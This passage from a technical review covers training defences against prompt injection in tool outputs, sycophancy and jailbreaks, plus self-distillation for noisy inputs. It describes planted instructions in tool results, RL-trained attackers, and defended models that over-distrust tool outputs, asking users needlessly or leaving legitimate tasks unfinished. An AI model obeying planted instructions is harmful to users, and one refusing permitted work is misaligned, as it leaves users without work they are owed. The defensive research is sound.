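| Open the inbox | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| Search the calendar | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Ask the user | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

Training on either target makes asking the user less likely. Training on the saved answer also makes searching the calendar less likely, although the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Such errors average out only over many sampled answers, and BCT usually has one per prompt.

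At the start of training, the student is identical to the teacher, so training on the teacher's full distribution for a clean input leaves the student unchanged. Training on the saved answer still changes the logits by +0.30, −0.25 and −0.05, even though the model already behaves as intended.

Each stored distribution covers only the next token. It can give the probability that the teacher searches the calendar, but not what the teacher would do after searching. Because the text is fixed, the student also gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

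### Legitimate and planted instructions in one tool output

A planted instruction is hardest to handle when it appears in the same tool output as a legitimate one. Suppose a user asks an assistant to change an account password. The tool emails a verification code to an inbox the assistant can read and reports this in its output, where an attacker has added an instruction to do something the user never requested. The assistant has to fetch the code and ignore the attacker's instruction.

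Dhouib and colleagues argue that earlier defences train a model to ignore planted instructions but give it little training in acting on genuine ones. A model can then do well by treating tool outputs only as information, never as a reason to act. SecAlign++, a defence by Chen and colleagues and the main comparison for RAISED, uses DPO with the model's answer to a clean instruction as the preferred response and its answer to the planted instruction alone as the dispreferred one. The training examples contain no tool calls, so training never rewards the model for acting on what a tool returns.

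The resulting over-distrust appears even without an attack. In the password task, one defended version of Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model from Google, stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish the job unaided. Across eleven such tasks on two models, the versions trained with SecAlign++ left six unfinished and those trained with supervised fine-tuning finished none, while the original models and the RAISED versions completed all eleven. Dhouib and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the failure and designed seven of them, so the counts do not measure how common it is.

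A better measure comes from *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which third-party content may include instructions the model needs to follow. Without an attack, Gemma completed 61.7% of these tasks before training, 45.6% after SecAlign++ and 60.0% after RAISED.

### How RAISED trains the model

RAISED aims to make the trained model behave under attack as the original model does when there is no attack. The assumed attacker can insert text into tool outputs but cannot change the user's request or inspect the model's weights. The attacks are static, meaning the attacker chooses the text without testing it on the defended model.

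A frozen copy of the model writes the practice tasks, solves them and writes the attacks, in separate calls that share no memory. Each task consists of a starting state, three to six tools written in Python, a user request and a check for success. The prompt steers many tasks towards three situations in which the model has to act on a tool output:

- The output reveals a necessary step that the user did not mention.
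- An error message or another intermediate result shows how to continue, for example by naming the right record.
- An action that seems to finish the job returns a provisional result and needs a follow-up.

In 30% of the cases where an output reveals a missing step, the prompt specifies wording that resembles a planted instruction, so the trained model cannot rely on tone to distinguish these outputs from planted instructions.

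The frozen copy then solves each task with real tool calls, always choosing the most probable token. For tasks that change something, the researchers keep only those where the success check fails at the start and passes at the end. They collect 10,000 solved tasks per model. When the frozen copy writes an attack, it sees the tool output, the attacker's goal and the available tools, but not the user's request or the full solution. Any extra tool the attack needs is also present in the clean version, so its presence does not reveal the attack.

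The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big),\qquad h'_i\in\{h_i,\tilde h_i\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a solved task, and $i$ runs over the tokens that the model wrote while solving it. The teacher's distribution $q_i$ always comes from the clean history $h_i$. The student, $p_\theta$, reads either $h_i$ or $\tilde h_i$, the same history with planted text, with an injection ratio of 0.5. The loss is forward KL. The clean examples keep the student's behaviour close to the original, and the injected ones teach it to behave the same way under attack.

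In the password task, the teacher reads the tool's genuine message and opens the inbox. The student receives the same target when the message also contains the attacker's sentence. The student's loss rises if it obeys the attacker or ignores the whole message.

Storing a probability for every entry in the vocabulary would take hundreds of times more space than RAISED uses. For each token, the researchers keep the teacher's 256 most probable entries and merge the rest into one bucket,

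$$q_i^{\text{rest}}=1-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_i^{256}}q_i(v),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_i^{256}$ is the set of entries kept. They do the same for the student, using the teacher's 256 entries, and compute the KL divergence over 257 outcomes. This takes about 15 gigabytes per model.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing only the top probabilities gives a student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and they linked this to worse performance when training models from scratch. The bucket reduces the problem by preserving the total probability of the remaining tokens. It loses how that probability is divided among them, but this matters little because the bucket usually holds only about 0.00001 of the total.

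### Drift on harmless inputs

A defence can change a model's behaviour on inputs that have nothing to do with attacks. To measure this drift, Dhouib and colleagues trained three copies of Gemma on the same 5,000 tool-use examples with planted text, one with supervised fine-tuning on fixed responses, one with DPO and one with self-distillation. They then took 500 science, trivia and arithmetic questions that the original model answers correctly, ran the original model's answers through each copy and compared the next-token distributions. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model in nats per token, and includes a longer run on 10,000 examples.

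| Training | Forward KL, 5,000 examples | Reverse KL, 5,000 examples | Forward KL, 10,000 examples | Reverse KL, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

After the shorter run, the self-distilled model had drifted from the original model 44 times less than the supervised fine-tuned model by forward KL and 55 times less by reverse KL. Its most probable token matched the original model's at 99.3% of positions.

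This comparison favours self-distillation, because its loss directly penalises distance from the original distribution. It is also weak evidence about BCT, because Dhouib and colleagues partly attribute the drift from fine-tuning to targets that come from another source, whereas BCT uses the model's own answers. They note that they have not shown that drift causes the loss of ability seen in defended models.

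DPO drifts because it controls only the gap between two answers. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. A small training step moves the weights by $\alpha(g_w-g_l)$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number, and this changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\alpha\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w^{\top}g_l\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\alpha\big(g_w^{\top}g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

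Suppose $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $g_w^{\top}g_l=1.5$ and $\|g_l\|^2=4$. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by $0.5\alpha$ and the rejected answer's by $2.5\alpha$. The gap widens by $2\alpha$, as it should under DPO, but both answers become less likely and the lost probability goes to other text.

### Results against planted instructions

The main tests used Gemma and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open-weight model with a different architecture. Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks, was used as a further test. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the table, "utility" is the percentage of user tasks the model completes when there is no attack, "under attack" is the percentage it completes when there is one, and "attacks" is the percentage of attacks that achieve their goal. All three are needed because a model could resist every attack by not using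 its tools, which would make it useless.

| Model | Defence | AgentDojo utility | Under attack | Attacks | AgentDyn utility | Under attack | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemma | SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemma | RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron | None | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 17.6 |
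| Nemotron | SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| Nemotron | RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen | None | 88.7 | 80.0 | 5.8 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen | SecAlign++ | 88.7 | 84.2 | 1.9 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | RAISED | 87.3 | 84.1 | 0.9 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 0.1 |

On AgentDojo, RAISED cut attack success against Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. The original model's utility without attacks was 84.5%, so RAISED recovered about four-fifths of the utility lost to the attacks. On AgentDyn, attack success fell just as steeply, but Gemma completed 55.5% of the attacked tasks both before and after training. The utility figures here deserve more weight than the attack figures, because *AgentDyn* mainly tests whether defences leave a model useful, and its attacks are relatively weak against the latest frontier models.

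Part of the difference in attack success on Nemotron comes from the amount of training. SecAlign++ used about 5,000 training examples, half as many as RAISED. With twice the training, SecAlign++ reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to RAISED's 0.5%. But the model's score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%, compared with 66.2% for RAISED. RAISED therefore stands out more for preserving the model's abilities than for stopping attacks. Models trained with RAISED scored close to the original models on ten general tests. Their tool use without attacks changed a little more. Gemma's score rose from 55.9% to 61.5% on one benchmark of workplace tasks, and Nemotron's fell from 46.2% to 42.7% on a conversational benchmark.

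Defences that don't change the model's weights gave mixed results. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that flags suspicious tool outputs, which the test set-up then deleted in full. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success against Gemma to 16.1%, but it also reduced utility under attack to 42.9%, well below the undefended model, because deleting an output also removes its legitimate content. Spotlighting puts markers around tool outputs and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. It did not help Gemma, against which 43.9% of attacks succeeded. On Qwen, it matched RAISED's 0.9% attack success with slightly higher utility (89.7%) and no training, so RAISED may offer little benefit over a well-designed prompt when a model already resists most attacks.

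To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, Dhouib and colleagues also trained Gemma on Glaive, an existing set of tool-use conversations, with instructions from unrelated conversations inserted into the tool outputs.

| Training data | Loss | AgentDojo utility | Attacks | AgentDyn utility | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
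| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 | 1.8 | 48.6 | 2.3 |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1 | 1.1 | 55.5 | 2.1 |
| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2 | 1.0 | 55.6 | 1.6 |
| Self-generated | Self-distillation | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

Every combination stopped nearly all the attacks, so the choice of loss and data mattered mainly for utility. Compared with training on Glaive data with the DPO loss, changing either the data or the loss raised utility on AgentDyn by about 7 points. When the researchers stopped steering task generation towards situations where the model must act on a tool output, utility fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, close to the Glaive results. The content of the tasks therefore seems to matter more than whether the model wrote them. AgentDyn results varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs with self-generated data, so the smaller gaps there are uncertain.

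RAISED also reduced the relative change that planted text caused in Gemma's activations, from 0.45 to 0.23 at the layer where the text had its largest effect. Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT on sycophancy moved clean and noisy activations further apart. The models and the noise also differed, so the loss may not explain the opposite results.

None of these results cover adaptive attackers, who test their text on the defended model and revise it. Dhouib and colleagues tried PISmith, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to improve attacks, but for most combinations of model and defence it never found a successful attack to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, because the search had failed. *SecOPD* (2026) addresses adaptive attacks with an on-policy version of the same idea. The original model, given the clean input, scores what the student writes under attack.

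### Typing errors and irrelevant text

Typing errors are a milder kind of noise, and here developers often have correct answers to train on. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, a paper at the ICLR conference, use such answers in a method called CoIPO. They attach the correct label to the clean prompt, to a noisy copy and to a clean prompt from an unrelated task. They then compare the model's predictions at the label's tokens,

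$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{\text{noisy}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{clean}}\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{\text{noisy}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{unrelated}}\big)\Big].$$

The target is the model's own prediction on the clean prompt, and the label only supplies the text on which to compare predictions. The prediction on the noisy prompt is the student's, so the loss is a reverse KL divergence. The loss as written has no stop-gradient, so training can also move the clean prediction towards the noisy one. The subtracted term discourages giving the same output for every prompt, because the model can lower its loss by predicting differently on the unrelated prompt.

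Neither term rewards the model for giving the correct label a high probability. Accuracy on clean prompts still rose considerably, which suggests that training also included an ordinary supervised loss. The published settings also suggest this, since they list a ratio of 1,000 for the contrastive part.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Alpaca, a version of Llama-7B tuned to follow instructions, on 25 sets of language tasks. They tested both models on five datasets with misspelt words, substituted synonyms, random strings of characters and irrelevant phrases. The noise column below shows the average accuracy over these four kinds of noise. CoIN, an earlier method, brings the model's internal states on reworded instructions closer together.

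| Model | Training | Clean prompts (%) | Noisy prompts (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 55.1 | 44.5 | 10.6 |
| Alpaca | Labels on noisy prompts | 57.3 | 54.1 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | CoIN | 61.9 | 57.8 | 4.1 |
| Alpaca | CoIPO | 67.0 | 63.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 75.3 | 71.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Labels on noisy prompts | 77.9 | 76.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoIN | 82.9 | 81.1 | 1.8 |
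| Qwen2.5-7B | CoIPO | 83.9 | 83.3 | 0.5 |

CoIPO gave the highest accuracy on noisy prompts for both models, but much of the gain on Alpaca came from better performance on the tasks in general. Accuracy on clean prompts rose by 11.9 points, and noise lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points with ordinary training on labels. CoIPO's advantage over labelled training on noisy prompts also shrank as models grew, from 6.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 3.9 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.9 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

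Some of the noise changes what the prompt asks for. In one example, synonym substitution turned a request to judge a sentence's "grammar" into a request to judge its "typist". In another, the irrelevant text included the instruction "just reply OK". The clean answer is a questionable target when the noisy prompt no longer states the task.

### Rewording without a clean version

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote to set the training target when prompts ask the same question in different words and none of them is the clean version. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 phrasings, then is trained to give the answer that more than half of the phrasings produced, whichever phrasing it sees. Questions without a majority answer are skipped. A second loss averages the token distributions from the phrasings that give the majority answer most confidently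 and pulls the other phrasings' distributions towards that average.

An earlier method, swarm distillation, used every phrasing as a teacher for every other. Hejabi and colleagues show why this is weaker. For $K$ fixed teacher distributions $q_i$ with average $\bar q$, and a student $p$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p)+\text{constant},$$

so each phrasing moves towards the average of all of them, good and bad. If three phrasings give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, swarm distillation aims for about 0.63. Flip-Flop Consistency pulls the third phrasing towards 0.85, the average of the other two, and the loss on the majority answer pushes all three higher.

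Across 11 classification datasets, Qwen2.5-3B's agreement between phrasings rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, rose by an average of 8.9 points. Swarm distillation raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly reduced agreement. Most of the improvement came from the majority vote, since training on the majority answer alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. Matching distributions added about half a point of F1 and did not improve agreement.

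The vote helps only where the majority is usually right. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, 99.6% of validation questions had a majority answer, but those answers had an F1 of 1.2. Training raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% and lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0. The training loss uses no correct answers, but Hejabi and colleagues used them to choose which version of each model to keep.

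The effect carried over to other datasets. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on each of eight datasets and tested on the ten others, F1 improved in 74 of the 80 combinations. In a separate test on four datasets, training on some phrasings generally improved F1 and agreement on phrasings not used in training. All the phrasings were well-formed templates, and the experiments did not include typing errors or deliberate attacks.

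## Correcting the student on its own noisy-input answers

Training on fixed text gives the student no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. If a blurred diagram leads the student to misread a length at the start of a response, each later step can build on the error.

On-policy distillation trains the student on text it writes itself. The student answers the noisy input, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* used this approach to improve mathematical reasoning, with a teacher that had seen a worked solution.

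### One wrong token

Suppose a diagram shows a rectangle with sides labelled 8 and 5, and the question asks for its area. The student sees a low-resolution copy in which the 8 looks like a 3. It writes, "The sides are 3 and 5, so the area is 15." The teacher sees the original diagram and scores the same sentence. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each number as one token with a single alternative.

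| Token the student wrote | Alternative | Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.04 |

Almost all of the correction falls on the misread digit. Like the student, the teacher gives the wrong answer, 15, a high probability, because its input includes the student's sentence as well as the diagram, and 15 is the product of 3 and 5. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) cites a similar finding by Agarwal and colleagues that when the teacher and student continue from the same flawed text about an image, the teacher's predictions drift towards the student's error. The teacher is therefore most useful at the token where an error begins.

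*Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure how much each token depends on the image. It compares the teacher's predictions with and without fine visual detail. The difference is large for a number that must be read from the diagram and close to zero for connecting words such as "so the area is".

On-policy training can also teach the student to recover from misreading a noisy input. If the teacher assigns some probability to a continuation such as "let me check that length again", training makes the student more likely to write it after a doubtful reading. This works only if the model already tends to check its work.

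### How NOPD works

NOPD, short for noisy student on-policy self-distillation, is the method in *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation*. It needs images with questions, but no answers and no second model. Each update has four steps:

1. The training program distorts the image in one of three ways, chosen at random: it adds noise, changes the brightness and contrast, or cuts the resolution to a half or a quarter.
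2. The model reads the question and the distorted image and writes one response of up to 2,048 tokens.
3. The same model, with the same weights, reads the question, the original image and that response, and computes a next-token distribution at every position.
4. The program computes the reverse KL divergence between the two distributions at each position and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

For a question $q$, an image $x$ and its distorted copy $\tilde x$, the loss is

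$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,\tilde x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\operatorname{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,x,y_{<t})]\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The response counts as fixed text during the update, so the gradient does not pass through the sampling in step 2.

The stop-gradient, sg, blocks the part of the gradient that would move the teacher's predictions towards the student's. In the rectangle example, the student's part of the gradient lowers the logit of 3 on the blurred diagram by 0.80 times the step size and raises the logit of 8 by the same amount. Without the stop-gradient, the teacher's part would raise the logit of 3 on the clear diagram by 0.55 times the step size, and the model would learn to misread the clear diagram as well.

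The stop-gradient removes this pressure but does not make collapse impossible. A model that ignores the image still has zero loss, and because both roles share their weights, an update made for the blurred diagram can change predictions on the clear one. The published ablations do not include a run without the stop-gradient, so the case for it is based on the form of the loss, not a measurement. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, adds that freezing the teacher's weights, a separate choice, limits how far the student can improve.

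The distortion supplies the whole training signal. Without it, the teacher and student are the same model reading the same image, so the loss and its gradient are zero and training should change nothing. As a control, the NOPD researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B without distortion at three sampling temperatures. The resulting models scored between 73.0% and 73.6% on the test set of Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams, compared with 73.2% before this training. With distortion, the scores were 77.8% to 78.0%. Since the control models should all be practically identical, their spread of about half a point gives a rough idea of chance variation.

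### Results and ablations

The main experiment trained two models on the 2,100 problems in Geometry3K's training set, using 100 updates of 32 responses each. MathVista is a broader set of mathematical questions about images. The baselines include GRPO with a reward for correct answers and two methods that learn from a larger model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Geometry3K validation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | Qwen3.5-2B, Geometry3K validation | Qwen3.5-2B, MathVista |
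|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 68.4 | 65.3 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's responses | 37.0 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 51.0 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| On-policy distillation from a larger model | 52.0 | 73.1 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| NOPD | 53.7 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 80.4 |

The model gained 20 points on Geometry3K even though its teacher began at only 33.7%. GRPO and distillation from a larger model, which use quite different feedback, brought the same model to 51% and 52%. The untrained model probably already had much of the necessary ability, and training on its own responses brought it out. Newer models gained less. After longer training on a larger mixture of data, the average gain over 12 benchmarks was 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 1.6 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

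The researchers tested their design choices on Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 76.1% on MathVista before training. In each row, the default setting scored 80.4%.

| Choice | Default | Alternatives (MathVista accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Reverse KL | Forward KL 78.1, Jensen–Shannon 79.8 |
| Teacher's weights | Synchronised with the student | Frozen 76.9, moving average 79.1 |
| Probabilities compared | Whole vocabulary | Only the tokens the student wrote 79.1 |
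| Length limit in training | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens 79.4, 4,096 tokens 80.5 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, so it falls between forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL did best here, but it corrects the student only weakly when the student is confident and wrong. If the student gave the true digit, 8, a probability of 0.001, reverse KL would raise the logit for 8 by about 0.01 times the step size, compared with 0.95 times for forward KL. The choice between forward and reverse KL also matters when noise has removed all the evidence.

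On the Geometry3K test set, adding noise raised accuracy more than any other single distortion, from 73.2% to 77.1%. The other two gave 74.4% and 76.8%, and mixing all three gave 78.0%.

### What clean test images can show

Every NOPD benchmark score comes from ordinary images, so the experiments do not show whether the trained model copes better with blur or noise, or how often its clean and noisy answers agree. The results support the paper's claim that NOPD lets a model improve without outside help, but they are only indirect evidence about robustness.

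A student could learn to treat noisy images exactly as the original model treats clean ones without becoming more accurate on clean images. With a frozen teacher, Qwen3.5-2B gained only 0.8 points on MathVista's clean images, compared with 4.3 points when the teacher was updated during training. The researchers suggest that the improving student becomes a better teacher. Training also changed the model's general style of reasoning, making its MathVista responses 57.9% shorter. A model could improve on clean images in these ways without becoming less sensitive to noise.

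### A second method with different choices

*Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method, S²VOPD, which also shows the original image to the teacher and a distorted copy to the student. Most of the details differ, however.

| Choice | NOPD | S²VOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's weights | The student's current weights | A moving average that takes in 5% of the student's weights per update |
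| Divergence | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary | Jensen–Shannon over the teacher's most probable tokens |
| Distortion | One of three types per image | Resolution cut to 30–60%, with added noise half the time |
| Responses per question | 1 | 8 |

Training with S²VOPD on 12,000 questions about natural images raised Qwen3.5-4B's average on six tests of fine visual detail from 70.7% to 77.4%. With a different set of 6,000 questions, the average reached 76.35%. Vision-OPD, whose teacher sees a marked region containing the answer, averaged 76.56% when trained on the same 6,000 questions, so S²VOPD achieved about 96% of Vision-OPD's gain without the marked regions. S²VOPD also raised the average on three mathematical benchmarks by 3.7 points. The evaluations again used undistorted images.

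Li and colleagues compared many more distortions than NOPD did. In these shorter-response runs, the untrained model averaged 70.6%. The best setting in each family of distortions scored 75.7% for removing detail across the image, 74.4% for changing colours and lighting, 74.3% for moving or rotating the picture, and 72.4% for hiding patches. A moderate strength usually worked best. For example, light, medium and heavy blur scored 74.2%, 75.7% and 75.1%, respectively.

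Cropping behaved differently. Mild, moderate and strong crops gave 71.5%, 68.8% and 67.4%, so the two stronger settings left the model worse than before training. The strongest crop also produced a larger gap between teacher and student than any other distortion. Li and colleagues conclude that a large gap helps only if the student's image still contains what the question asks about.

Their other ablations partly agree with NOPD's. Forward KL was again the weakest choice, at 74.7%, but Jensen–Shannon (76.1%) beat reverse KL (75.5%). Freezing the teacher lowered the score by only 0.4 points, and scores at three moving-average speeds differed by up to 0.8 points with no trend. This suggests that the main source of the gain was the distortion rather than the teacher's progress. In NOPD, however, freezing the teacher removed most of the gain on MathVista.

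The control without distortion is harder to interpret. The moving-average teacher starts as a copy of the student, so the training loss starts at zero and the student should hardly change. The trained student scored 70.5% in one evaluation but 65.2% in another with a shorter response limit, although the limit made almost no difference to the untrained model. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in score to training that amplifies the teacher's confident errors. Rounding errors may have caused the first changes, since an exact copy gives the student nothing to learn.

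### Tests on noisy prompts in text models

Han and colleagues provide the direct test of robustness that the image experiments lack. In their on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the student answers a prompt containing a user's wrong suggestion or a jailbreak. A frozen copy of the original model scores the answer, but sees only the plain question or request. For each token $y_t$ that the student wrote, the training signal is

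$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

When $\delta_t$ is positive, the student gave the token a higher probability than the teacher did, and training makes the token less likely. In the rectangle example, $\delta_t$ is 2.48 for the misread 3. If the student had written 8, $\delta_t$ would have been −0.87 and training would have made 8 more likely. The sum of $\delta_t$ over a response, averaged over many responses, is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' whole answers.

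Averaged over three models, OPCT cut the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Accuracy rose on prompts with suggestions and barely changed on plain questions, and every model gave the same answer to both versions at least 88% of the time. These results are much better evidence of robustness than a clean benchmark score. However, as with BCT, the models may have learned only to distrust suggestions.

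On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the two methods did about equally well. To test them harder, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker succeeded on 12% of held-out harmful requests against BCT and none against OPCT. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 4% and 1%, respectively. The size of BCT's disadvantage is uncertain, because BCT's average failure rate is 5% in the paper's results section, while the abstract implies 13%.

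OPCT also preserved more of the models' other abilities than BCT did. After sycophancy training with OPCT, gpt-oss-20b stayed within about 7 points of its original scores on three general tests, while BCT lowered those scores by 15 to 35 points. The BCT runs on that model had other problems, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of on-policy training. OPCT takes more compute, since every update requires new responses from the student and a pass through the teacher, while BCT can reuse saved answers.

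### Whether the teacher should move

Experimental results conflict on how the teacher's weights should change, and the most thorough experiment contradicts NOPD. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with a range of update schedules for the teacher. The teacher received the same question as the student plus a successful response or other feedback, so the experiment did not compare clean and noisy inputs.

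| Teacher's weights | Accuracy after 100 updates (%) |
|---|---|
| Copied from the student every update | None: training collapsed by update 10 |
| Copied every 2 updates | 22.5 |
| Copied every 50 updates | 75.5 |
| Moving average, 4% per update | 71.3 |
| Frozen | 69.7 |

Copying the student's weights to the teacher at every update worked best for NOPD but failed almost at once for Guo and colleagues. Responses grew past 8,000 tokens by the tenth update and reached nearly 17,000 by the fourteenth. Guo and colleagues explain that a teacher identical to the student has no older behaviour to counter the student's drift. Their learning rate was also ten times NOPD's, and they allowed responses four times as long, which left more room for runaway growth. No experiment has tested which of these differences matters.

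Copying the student into the teacher every 50 updates looked best after 100 updates, but in longer training accuracy fell to zero at update 189, after the teacher had copied the student during an unstable period. Guo and colleagues then allowed copying only when training rewards had risen and response lengths were steady. Accuracy reached 80.6% after 300 updates, compared with 72.5% for a frozen teacher. However, computing the rewards requires known correct answers, which are often unavailable in clean-to-noisy training.

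Other studies are similarly split between moving-average and frozen teachers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a moving average worked best, since a frozen teacher was stable but limited the student's improvement, and using the current student as teacher made training diverge. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to handle private information appropriately, reached the same ranking. By contrast, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that even a slowly moving teacher made responses shorter and more confident with each round, and reduced accuracy more than a frozen one did. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which spreads a model's existing safety behaviour across languages, a frozen teacher gave the best balance, and a moving average of 5% per update caused a severe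 collapse.

A teacher that changes during training makes most sense when the aim is to learn something new. When the aim is robustness, the target is usually the original model's behaviour on clean inputs, and only a frozen teacher keeps that target fixed. OPCT and EchoDistill both freeze the teacher. A synchronised teacher can improve behaviour on clean inputs, as in NOPD, but the loss doesn't tie that behaviour to the original model.

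### When noise on the teacher's side helps more

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) report seemingly opposite results in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*. They trained a 135-million-parameter language model from scratch to match the predictions of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. For the first half of training, they blended small random amounts of other tokens into each input token, then switched to clean text for the rest.

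Adding noise to both models' inputs lowered the student's loss on clean text by an average of 0.015 nats over three runs. Adding noise to the teacher's input alone gave about 90% of that reduction, and adding it to the student's input alone gave about a third.

Cai and colleagues aimed instead for a small model that predicts clean text well, and they did not test it on noisy text. Their student could also learn a lot from its teacher without any noise, because it started with random weights and the teacher was a larger, trained model. In NOPD, the teacher and student have the same weights and differ only because of the noise. Moving the noise to the teacher's side there would train the model to treat clean images as it now treats distorted ones. Cai and colleagues also used fixed text and forward KL, so their student never trained on its own responses.

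The type of noise mattered too. Blending leaves the original token in the input, so a teacher given the blended text can still make a sensible prediction. Cai and colleagues also tried replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones, in a single run of each version. Replacing tokens only in the student's input gained 0.013 nats, while replacing them in both the student's and teacher's inputs gained only 0.003. Replacement removes the original token, so a teacher given the altered text predicts how a different text continues.

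## Rewarding agreement in group-relative policy optimisation

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities at every token, whereas reinforcement learning needs only one number, the reward, for each finished response. A developer can base the reward on anything a program can measure, including how well the response agrees with the model's other responses. The experiments below all build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) credit DeepSeekMath, a mathematical reasoning project, with introducing GRPO.

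### How GRPO updates a model

Suppose a model answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ that earns a reward $R(y)$, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training should raise the average reward, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

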